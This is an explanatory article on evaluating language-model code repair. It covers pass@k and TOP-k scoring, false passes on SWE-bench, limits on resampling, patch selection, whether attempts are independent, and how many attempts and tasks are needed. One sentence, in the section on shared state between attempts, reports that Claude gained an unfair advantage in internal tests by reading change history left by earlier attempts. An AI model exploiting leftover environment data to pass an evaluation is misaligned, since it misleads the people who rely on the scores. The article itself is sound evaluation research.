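Tian and colleagues wrote that they chose five attempts because most developers are willing to review at most five generated answers. They based this on a June 2021 survey of 103 software practitioners, reported in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021). The survey asked how many automatically generated patches people would be "willing to review before losing trust/interest in the technique". Of the respondents, 72% said up to five, 22% said up to ten, and 6% said it would depend on the situation.

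This question measures how patient respondents expected to be. It doesn't show what they did or whether they could pick out a correct patch. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so their patience with today's tools may differ.

Later papers have taken different limits from the same survey answers. *T5APR* (2023), a repair-tool paper, cites the survey for a limit of five patches, while Luo and colleagues cite it for a limit of around ten. Both are defensible because 72% of respondents would stop by five and 94% by ten. Luo and colleagues use five themselves, but they cite a different study for it, by Kochhar and colleagues. They say that study found that developers abandon a repair tool if five attempts yield no suitable fix. *MORepair*, discussed earlier, cites what appears to be the same finding but describes it as being about identifying the bug, which is a different task from choosing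 a patch.

*User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023) reports how many suggestions in total 34 Bloomberg engineers wanted for a proposed change of about 100 lines. Of the 34, 32% wanted up to five and another 32% up to ten. The suggestions could concern several unrelated problems, so these answers are weak evidence of how many alternative fixes for one bug an engineer would read.

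### Whether people can recognise a correct patch

An experiment in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing recognition. Two groups of developers tried to repair faulty C programs, knowing which line was wrong. One group also received five automatically generated patches for that line, exactly one of which was correct.

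The tool had succeeded every time by the best-of-five standard. Yet the developers with the patches were no faster than the others and did not produce more correct repairs. They spent much of their effort understanding the bug and how each patch related to the original code. That may explain the result, because a developer who understands a one-line bug well enough to choose among five patches can probably write the fix.

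People also disagree about which patches are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on 118 of the patches, or 62%. None of the developers maintained the programs, so someone who knew the code might do better. But a user who asks a model to fix an unfamiliar program is in much the same position as these developers.

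### Passing the tests and being correct

Automatic tests don't depend on a person's patience, since a computer can run them on thousands of patches, but a test suite checks only some inputs. Noller and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should copy n characters from one array to another and return the number copied. The faulty version crashes when one of the arrays is shorter than n. There are three tests, and the correct result is 3 in each. A patch that always stops after three characters therefore passes them all, but it fails when the function should copy five.

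Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests and "correct" if it does what the program's users need. Of the plausible patches that T5APR generated, 2,309 were correct, but 344 of these came after a wrong patch for the same bug that also passed the tests. A programmer who always accepted the first passing patch would have missed 15% of the correct patches.

SWE-bench has the same weakness. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still count as a success. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the study, the researchers ran all of the developers' tests on 877 accepted patches from three systems, and 68 of them (8%) failed.

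The researchers also generated new tests to compare each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' own fix, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the official fix is therefore a reason to inspect a patch more closely, but not proof that it is wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested far more patches. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, starting with code that the existing tests had missed. GPT-5 then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed, and added tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of them. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

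One issue concerned how Django passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original test used only a text password. The new tests also used non-text passwords, such as integers, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert the value to text.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the official fix. The 19.8% figure already reflects their corrections to those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe every rejected patch as incorrect, but the tests cannot establish that, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a password setting has to accept an integer. Even if a fair number of the rejections were mistaken, the benchmark would still be accepting many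 wrong patches.

### What false passes do to each score

False passes usually inflate TOP-k more than AVG-k on difficult tasks. Suppose a model never truly solves a task, but 2% of its attempts pass the tests anyway. The expected AVG-5 is 2%. The expected TOP-5 is the chance of at least one false pass in five attempts, which is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. The expected TOP-100 is 87%.

On easier tasks, the effect reverses. If a fraction p of attempts are correct and another fraction q are false passes, AVG-k rises by q, while TOP-k rises by

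(1 − p)^k − (1 − p − q)^k

For q = 2% and five attempts, this gives:

| True success rate | Rise in AVG-5 (points) | Rise in TOP-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | less than 0.1 |

The two effects are equal at a success rate of about a third. Above that rate, the five usually include a correct patch anyway, so a false pass rarely changes the TOP-5 result.

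The calculation also assumes that false passes occur independently. If 100 unsolvable tasks each have a 2% chance of a false pass on every attempt, TOP-5 rises by 9.6 points. If the model instead makes the same undetected mistake every time on two of the tasks and never gets a false pass on the other 98, both scores rise by two points. In the Django example, 25 patches from the leading agents contained the same mistake, which suggests that repeated mistakes are common.

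### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a user keeps requesting answers and submits one that passes an imperfect check. The check accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. Each attempt then produces an accepted answer with probability

s = p + f(1 − p)

If the user submits a random accepted answer, or simply the first, a formula from Iyengar gives the probability that it is correct after k attempts:

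(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The second factor is the chance that the check accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. The success rate can therefore never exceed p / s. With f = 5%, the results are:

| True success rate | Attempts | A correct answer exists | The check accepts something | The submitted answer is correct |
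|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

In the last row, a researcher who measured TOP-100 with the same imperfect check would report almost 100%, but the user would get a correct answer only 17% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling matters in practice. They had models write programs for HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They used the original tests as the imperfect check, then used much larger test suites to determine which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's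 first tries.

In October 2026, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their main finding was about a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both findings can be true because the first rate can rise while the second falls. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 1,000 attempts give 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones that pass, so 31% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, 1,000 attempts give 900 correct programs and 30 wrong ones that pass, so 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are probably harder to detect because they are closer to being right.

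The ceiling disappears when the check never passes a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. With a proof checker, best-of-k success is close to what a user can obtain, because the user needs only one accepted proof.

### Choosing without the official tests

A benchmark's official tests usually come from someone who knows the answer. A user with a new bug has no such tests and needs another way to choose among the k answers. If c of the k answers to a task are correct, a random pick succeeds with probability c/k, so its expected score over the benchmark is AVG-k. A perfect selector succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct, so it scores TOP-k. Real methods usually score between the two, although a method that favours wrong answers can do worse than a random pick.

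The simplest method is a majority vote, which suits problems with short answers such as numbers. Voting works well when the correct answer is the most common one, but if a wrong answer is more common, further attempts make the vote more likely to pick it. On the MATH problems described above, majority voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off at about 43%, although the attempts eventually included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

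Patches are harder to vote on because two correct ones can look different. One alternative is to have a model write tests from the bug description and then discard the patches that fail them. Stroebl and colleagues left open how well such tests would work, and an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 tasks gives a partial answer. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests, 50 (22%) failed the hidden official tests. For GPT-4o it was 58 of 176 (33%). A model that misunderstands the request can build the same misunderstanding into both the patch and the test. The failure rate rose slightly when the models could revise their patches after seeing the results of the model-written tests.

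Model-written tests also reject good patches. In a filtering experiment on the SWT-Bench benchmark, only 47.8% of the patches that such tests accepted were correct by the official tests, and the filter discarded four in five of the correct patches. If only one of five patches is correct, such a filter will usually discard it. Another benchmark, SWEPatchTest, measures whether generated tests accept every correct patch in a varied collection and reject every wrong one. The best configuration did this on 9% of tasks. Its tests met a simpler requirement, failing on the original bug and passing on the official fix, on 59% of tasks. Meeting that requirement is therefore a poor guide to whether tests can tell correct patches from wrong ones.

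A third approach uses a judge, a language model that reads each answer and scores or accepts it. Iyengar analysed a judge trained to assess patches for SWE-bench Verified. Given one correct and one wrong patch for the same issue, the judge scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time. When the agent made only one attempt per issue, using the judge to reject doubtful patches lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge discarded some correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead. Strict filtering became worthwhile at about four attempts per issue.

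Asking more judges does not always help, because they often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one changed final success there by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. A score that combined many judges and scoring models beat the ordinary judges on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judgment on GPQA.

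### How much of the gap selection can close

Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, compared four ways to pick a patch from their agents' four attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified: a random pick, a perfect pick and two practical methods. Both practical methods choose the patch that most resembles the others, much as a majority vote would. One compares the lines of code that each patch adds and deletes.

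The other method uses information from inside the model. The models in this experiment contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each token. The researchers recorded which experts processed the least predictable quarter of each patch's tokens, and submitted the patch whose record was most similar to those of the other patches.

| Model | Random pick | Similar code | Similar routing | Perfect pick |
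|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 45.3% | 49.2% | 51.0% | 62.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 38.7% | 40.0% | 41.2% | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 57.2% | 62.0% | 61.2% | 71.5% |
| Average of all six gpt-oss settings | 44.9% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 50.6% |

The random pick corresponds to AVG-4 and the perfect pick to TOP-4, for the 496 to 498 issues with at least two patches to compare. Averaged over the gpt-oss settings, TOP-4 is 16 points higher than AVG-4, and each practical method closes about a fifth of that gap. A developer who saw only the TOP-4 score would expect to resolve 61% of the issues, but the better of these methods would resolve 48%.

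Comparing the code itself worked about as well as looking inside the model. On the Qwen patches, only routing succeeded on ten issues, and only the code comparison succeeded on nine. The code comparison is simpler and also works with models whose internals are not public.

Some of the remaining gap may not be real, because the perfect pick relies on SWE-bench's official tests and counts an issue as resolved even when the only patch that passes them is incorrect. Methods that favour similar patches tend to reject a correct patch when the other three attempts share a mistake. Best-of-k success differs most from average success on these tasks.

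### What checking costs

Suppose reviewing a patch costs c, a correct patch is worth V, and the reviewer always recognises a correct patch. If the next patch has probability p of being correct, reviewing it is worthwhile when pV is greater than c. With a success rate of 0.2, a correct patch must be worth more than five times the cost of a review.

That condition can be hard to meet for ordinary bugs. In the survey by Noller and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they needed no more than two hours on average to fix a bug themselves. If each review takes 20 minutes and one patch in five is correct, finding a correct patch takes 100 minutes on average. The developer would save little time, and might save none counting the bugs on which every patch fails.

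Failed attempts are also a reason to stop. Suppose each patch a model writes has an 80% chance of being correct for half of all programs and no chance for the rest. The first patch then has a 40% chance of being correct. If it fails, the program is more likely to be one the model never fixes, so the chance for the second patch is only 13%. After two failures it is 3%. A reviewer who reads up to five patches per program, stopping early only for a correct one, would waste most of the effort on programs the model cannot fix.

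Running automatic tests costs much less than human review, but accepting a wrong answer can be harmful. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. They assumed that the attempts themselves were free. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they tested.

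More attempts eventually did harm. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts went to the harder ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The best limit on attempts varied a good deal between models when the penalty was small. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning a user would do better not to ask the model at all.

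## What makes attempts independent

The formulas for TOP-k, pass@k and pass^k assume that attempts at a task are independent. This means that, for a task with a known success rate p, the result of one attempt does not change the chance that another succeeds.

Nobody knows p in practice, so a failure does change what we should expect, as in the earlier example of a reviewer reading patches. Those attempts are still independent, because a failed patch changes what the reviewer knows about the program but doesn't affect the next patch.

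Independent attempts can produce identical answers. Claude Opus 4.6 often repeated the same patch in Mastora and Sullivan's experiment, probably because it is consistent. Duplicates are therefore a reason to check the setup, but they don't prove that the attempts were linked.

The basic precaution is to start a new conversation for each attempt, because earlier answers in the same conversation would affect the later ones.

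### What can link separate conversations

Reusing a seed can make separate conversations identical. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, vLLM's seed is 0 by default, so a researcher who restarts vLLM for each attempt can get the same replies every time, even at a temperature above 0. Attempts in SGLang's deterministic mode also need different seeds, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

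Stored replies have the same effect. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can save a model's replies and reuse them when the same request is repeated. UK AISI's *Caching* lists the attempt number among the things that normally have to match, so each of five attempts gets its own reply. If a researcher turns off that requirement, all five get the same reply. Saved replies last a week by default, so repeating a whole evaluation the next day with the cache on would only reproduce the old results. Prompt caching, which many companies offer, doesn't cause this problem because it reuses only the processing of the request, and the model still writes a new reply.

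Attempts made in separate ChatGPT chats may not be independent. With the Memory setting on, a new chat can use information from past chats (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*), so a second attempt may draw on the first. A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message (OpenAI, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*). Five personalised temporary chats could therefore all use the same older memory but no information from one another. If that memory stays the same throughout, it is part of the setup. It may raise or lower p for that user, but the attempts are still independent.

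Agents can also leave files behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a clean environment for every attempt. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project's change history, which included work from earlier attempts. Leftover files or too little memory can also make several attempts fail together.

The computers that run the agent's commands also affect its success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, was six percentage points higher with no memory or processor limits than with the strictest ones. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution.

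If p is the success rate for a fixed setup, a constant limit lowers p without making attempts dependent, though Anthropic's advice on evaluations treats attempts that fail because of the same limit as not independent. Attempts become dependent when they share a limit that varies, for example when several share a machine that sometimes runs short of memory. Anthropic's staff have also noticed success rates changing with the time of day, but they have not measured this formally.

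A company may change the model partway through an evaluation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per service every 20 months. A change is therefore unlikely to interrupt an evaluation that takes an afternoon, but it is a bigger risk for a researcher who adds new attempts to last year's results. Almost all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. For models with dated versions, UK AISI recommends requesting a specific one, because a general name such as "gpt-5.5" can later refer to a different version.

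### The cost of correlated attempts

The correlation r between two attempts at a task is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. Each attempt has variance p(1 − p), and two different attempts have covariance r × p(1 − p). Adding the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, then dividing by k², gives the variance of the average of k attempts:

(p(1 − p) / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

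The first factor is the variance for independent attempts, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)r. For five attempts with r = 0.2, this is 1.8, which makes them worth only 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, independent attempts. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Attempts made | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.5 | Worth at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
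| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1 |

If attempts have correlation r, they never provide more information than 1/r independent attempts, however many a researcher makes. At r = 0.2, the limit is five. Copies of one reply have r = 1, whether they come from a cache, a repeated seed or a deterministic system at temperature 0.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 72% of the time when the servers are quiet and 28% of the time when they are busy, and the two conditions are equally common. Its overall success rate is 50%. If a researcher makes all five attempts in the same hour, the correlation between attempts is about 0.2. The expected AVG-5 is still 50%, but the expected TOP-5 is 90%, compared with 97% for independent attempts. The chance that all five succeed rises from 3% to 10%. Such correlation makes average success noisier without biasing it, but it lowers best-of-k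 success and makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

Running each attempt at a separate, randomly chosen time would make the attempts independent again. Anthropic similarly recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days. If the attempts were spread over a week, the chance of the model changing during that week would be only about 1%, given the rate of suspected changes above.

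### Retries that see the failed answer

Some researchers deliberately let later attempts depend on earlier ones. The best-known example in program repair is ChatRepair, which Xia and Zhang (2023) built using ChatGPT and describe in *Keep the Conversation Going*. The first prompt contains the faulty code and information about a test it fails. If the model's patch fails, ChatRepair adds the patch and the new test result to the conversation and prompts the model again. After three failed exchanges, it starts again from the first prompt. Once a patch passes, ChatRepair prompts the model for alternatives, in case the tests missed an error in the passing patch.

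In one example, the model's first patch did not compile because it used an undefined name. Given the error message, the model wrote a second patch that compiled but still failed the original test. The third patch passed.

ChatRepair correctly fixed 162 of 337 Java bugs from Defects4J. On the older part of the collection it fixed 114, compared with 80 for ChatGPT without the conversation. But ChatGPT without the conversation also lacked the test failures, so the gap doesn't show how much the retries helped. A smaller experiment on 80 bugs isolates the effect of the retries better, because every version received the test information at the start. Requests that never included earlier patches produced a passing patch for the fewest bugs.

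Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair*. The original ChatRepair tool was unavailable, so they rebuilt it and compared their version with independent requests to rewrite the faulty method. Each approach called ChatGPT 24 times for each of 53 Defects4J bugs. The independent requests fixed 23 bugs and ChatRepair fixed 18.

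That difference is too small to show that independent requests are better. Even if independent requests fixed every bug that ChatRepair fixed and five more, a five-to-none split would occur by chance about one time in 16. But the result is no evidence that the conversation helped. Xia and Zhang designed the conversation partly to avoid repeated patches, yet when the rebuilt version was asked for alternatives, 65% of the patches it produced were duplicates.

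### Newer comparisons with fresh attempts

A retry can succeed because the model learned from its mistake or because it had another chance. To separate the two, researchers need to compare retries with the same number of fresh attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) counted each repair as another generated program, so it compared up to 50 independent programs with up to 25 initial programs and one repair of each.

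Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effects further. Three small Qwen models tried 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. The retries were either fresh attempts or one of three kinds that showed the model its failed program. One added only a notice that the program was wrong, one added the test output, and one also asked the model to explain the mistake before rewriting the program. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once:

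| Model size (parameters) | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | With test output | With test output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Retries with test output seem to add 12 points to that, compared with 18 for fresh attempts. Seeing the failed program seems to have made the retries less effective. When the model could see it, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. Adding solutions to other tasks to the request had no clear effect, so its length was probably not the problem.

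The disadvantage of using feedback shrank as the models improved, and other studies suggest that feedback can help stronger ones. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five fresh attempts with up to five attempts that used error messages, on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Fresh attempts did better with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (79.9% to 76.8%), but feedback did better with the 70-billion-parameter one (93.3% to 90.9%) and with one of the other two models, and tied with the last. However, feedback's lead with the larger Llama model is only four problems, and that model's first-attempt score varied by three points between sessions. The temperature also differed, at 0 for the retries and 0.8 for the fresh attempts.

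Arimbur also concluded that retrying with feedback uses fewer tokens than making fresh attempts, with the larger Llama model using 112,000 instead of 231,000. But the model stopped retrying after a success, while it always made all five fresh attempts. It solved about 83% of the problems on the first try, so if it had also stopped making fresh attempts after a success, it would have averaged at most about 1.7 per problem. That would take roughly 78,000 tokens, fewer than the retries used.

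The kind of feedback also matters. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) examines tasks that four Qwen models had failed to solve in six tries with ordinary error messages. The models then got either six fresh attempts or a new series of retries with a trace, a copy of the program showing the values its variables took during the failed test. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks are mostly practical programming, fresh attempts solved 22.4% of these failures. Retries with a trace solved 29.5% according to the results table, although the abstract gives 26.7%. The trace helped the 72-billion-parameter model more, which solved 58 of its 214 failed tasks with it and 34 without.

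On LiveCodeBench, which contains harder algorithmic problems, fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 failures and retries with a trace solved 22. This difference could easily be due to chance. A trace shows where a program goes wrong, but it may not help a model that has chosen the wrong algorithm.

The success of fresh attempts on these tasks doesn't prove they are better than ordinary retries. Running the original procedure again would also have solved some of the tasks, because its first try is a fresh attempt, and about 9% of fresh attempts succeeded on BigCodeBench.

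None of these comparisons included the strongest models of 2026. The trend suggests that feedback would help them more, but how much more is uncertain.

Retries with feedback also need different scores. The chance of success can change from one try to the next, so the share of successful tries does not estimate a single p. The usual estimator for pass@k doesn't apply either, because it treats the tries as interchangeable. Researchers can instead report the share of tasks solved by the end of each round. For the larger Llama model, this was 82.9% after one round, 89.6% after two and 93.3% after five. Both Verma and Arimbur call such scores "pass@1", although a task counts as solved if any try so far has succeeded.

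A researcher can measure how much the results vary by repeating the whole conversation from the start. Each complete conversation then counts as one attempt, just as an agent's attempt can include running and correcting its code several times.

### Stopping at the first success

Researchers can also stop making fresh attempts as soon as one succeeds, which saves money. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Large Language Model on Software Engineering*, used this method on 151 faulty Java programs from AtCoder, a programming contest website. In each round, they sent ChatGPT a new request for every program it had not yet fixed. They stopped when three rounds in a row produced no new fixes, which happened after 35 rounds.

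ChatGPT fixed 51 programs in the first round, 19 in the second and five in the third. By the end, it had fixed 109. TOP-1 was 34%, TOP-3 was 50% and TOP-35 was 72%. Stopping once a program is fixed doesn't affect these scores, because further attempts cannot undo a success.

The number of rounds affects comparisons with other models. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's 109 fixes with 79 for CodeT5, an older model that produced 50 patches per program. After three rounds, ChatGPT had fixed only 75.

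Three rounds without a new fix also don't prove that ChatGPT couldn't fix the remaining 42 programs. If it had a 1% chance of fixing each program per attempt, there would still be a 28% chance of three rounds with no fixes. ChatGPT later fixed 25 of the 42 when the researchers sent new requests that included information about the error. It then fixed nine of the other 17 in conversations with feedback, but the researchers did not compare these conversations with the same number of fresh requests.

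Average success is harder to calculate when attempts stop early. Suppose p is 0.5 and the model gets at most five tries. Dividing successes by attempts made gives:

| First success | Probability | Successes / attempts made |
|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Try 2 | 0.250 | 1/2 |
| Try 3 | 0.125 | 1/3 |
| Try 4 | 0.063 | 1/4 |
| Try 5 | 0.031 | 1/5 |
| None | 0.031 | 0 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.69 instead of 0.5. The score is too high because an early success ends the attempts before later failures can lower it.

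Dividing total successes by total attempts fixes this only if every task is equally hard. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so average success is 0.5. The hard tasks use about four attempts each and the easy ones about one, so the combined figure is 0.27. Calculating that ratio for each task and then averaging gives 0.58. Using only the first attempt at each task gives an unbiased estimate, but it is as noisy as any other single run. The stopped attempts also cannot be used to measure how often a model succeeds every time.

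### Different wordings of the same request

Repeated attempts at the same prompt, even if they are independent, measure only the variation that occurs with that wording. A user might write "Fix the bug in this function" or "This function has a bug. Please correct it". The two requests mean the same thing, but a model could have a success rate of 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. A thousand attempts with the first wording would measure its success rate precisely but wouldn't reveal the lower rate with the second.

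The correlation formula shows how much this matters for someone who wants the average success rate across wordings. Suppose that average is 0.5, and the rates for individual wordings have a standard deviation of 0.1. Attempts that share a wording then have a correlation of 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.04. A hundred attempts can be divided in several ways:

| Wordings | Attempts with each | Standard error |
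|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

Using ten wordings instead of one nearly halves the standard error without adding attempts. It also shows how much the wording matters, which a single attempt with each of 100 wordings would not.

Best-of-k success can hide the effect of a prompt's wording. Xia and Zhang tested two opening instructions in ChatRepair, their program repair system. One told ChatGPT it was a helpful assistant, and the other told it that it was a program repair tool. Each instruction led to passing patches for 64 of 80 bugs, after an average of 24.2 tries with the first and 21.9 with the second. ChatRepair could make up to 200 tries per bug, which could hide even a large difference in the success rate per try.

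## How many attempts and how many tasks are needed

Five attempts per task can be plenty or far too few, depending on whether we want to know about a single task, a model's average score, its success over many more attempts, or the difference between two models. For some of these questions, extra attempts cannot make up for having too few tasks.

### What a few attempts show about one task

A model with success rate p fails a task n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A common convention is to reject any success rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is then

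1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 299 | 0.01 |

After five wrong patches, a programmer still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that almost half of all further patches would be right. It takes 59 failures in a row to put the upper limit on the success rate below 0.05. From about 20 failures onwards, 3/n is a good approximation of this limit, where n is the number of failures.

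The same formula gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is 29 if the success rate is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01. It also works in reverse when every attempt succeeds. Five successes out of five show only that the success rate is probably above 0.55.

The convention applies to a task chosen in advance. If a model solves each of 1,000 tasks 45% of the time, it will fail all five attempts on about 50 of them by chance. A researcher who selects the failed tasks afterwards will therefore include some that are not very hard.

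A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely each success rate seemed before the attempts, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, there is a 95% probability after five failures in five attempts that the rate is below 0.39. With the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, the limit is 0.31. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the limits are 0.029 with the uniform prior and 0.019 with the Jeffreys prior.

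These limits always leave some uncertainty, whereas the simple standard error is zero after five failures. But with only a few attempts, the limits depend noticeably on the prior. Hariri and colleagues, who propose a Bayesian method for scoring benchmarks, warn that researchers could choose a prior that exaggerates a model's performance, and ask them to document the one they use.

### Success over more attempts than anyone made

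The usual estimator for pass@k needs at least k attempts per task. To estimate pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts, researchers have to extrapolate, and very different extrapolations may fit the same data.

Consider two imaginary models. Model X has a success rate of 0.25 on half the tasks and 0.75 on the other half. Model Y has a rate of 0 on an eighth of the tasks, 0.5 on three quarters and 1 on the remaining eighth. After three attempts at each task, both models will on average have no successes on 22% of tasks, one on 28%, two on 28% and three on 22%. Yet they differ at larger k:

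| k | pass@k, model X | pass@k, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.875 |

Testing a million more tasks with three attempts each would not distinguish X from Y. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that this problem is general. With n attempts per task, the distribution of success counts determines only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n over the tasks. The share of tasks that fail all k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves powers of p up to p^k. If k is larger than n, the success counts do not determine all the averages needed to calculate this share.

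One exception is a very large collection in which each task gives the same result on all of its attempts. Each success rate must then be 0 or 1, and further attempts will not change the results. Usually, though, a range of values remains possible.

Singh and Singh measured that range using public records of Llama-3 models that made 10,000 attempts at each problem. They calculated what researchers could have concluded about 1,000 attempts if they had made only 16 or 64 attempts per problem, but had an unlimited supply of similar problems:

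| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range possible from 16 attempts | Range possible from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion parameters | 6.7% | 0.1–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70 billion parameters | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70 billion parameters | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70 billion parameters | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

Sixty-four attempts would have been enough in these four cases, but the method needs very precise success counts, which real benchmarks are too small to provide. Singh and Singh also give a cautious formula for a limited number of tasks. Suppose a 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks with no success in n attempts runs from a to b. Then the share still unsolved after k attempts lies between a^(k/n) and b. The upper limit is b because extra attempts can't undo a success. For the smaller model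 on MATH, 16 attempts at each of 128 problems would typically give a range from almost 0 to 42%.

We can apply this formula to ChatGPT's repairs of student programs. ChatGPT failed all five attempts on 285 of the 1,783 programs (16%, with an interval of about 14% to 18%). Its success rate within 50 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 82% to almost 100%.

Narrower forecasts need an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. A common practice is to plot pass@k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and that a straight line may fit small values of k but not large ones.

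Their alternative assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose the distribution's two parameters, α and β, to make the observed success counts most likely. The predicted share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. In their tests, this formula predicted the results of large experiments much better than the straight line did.

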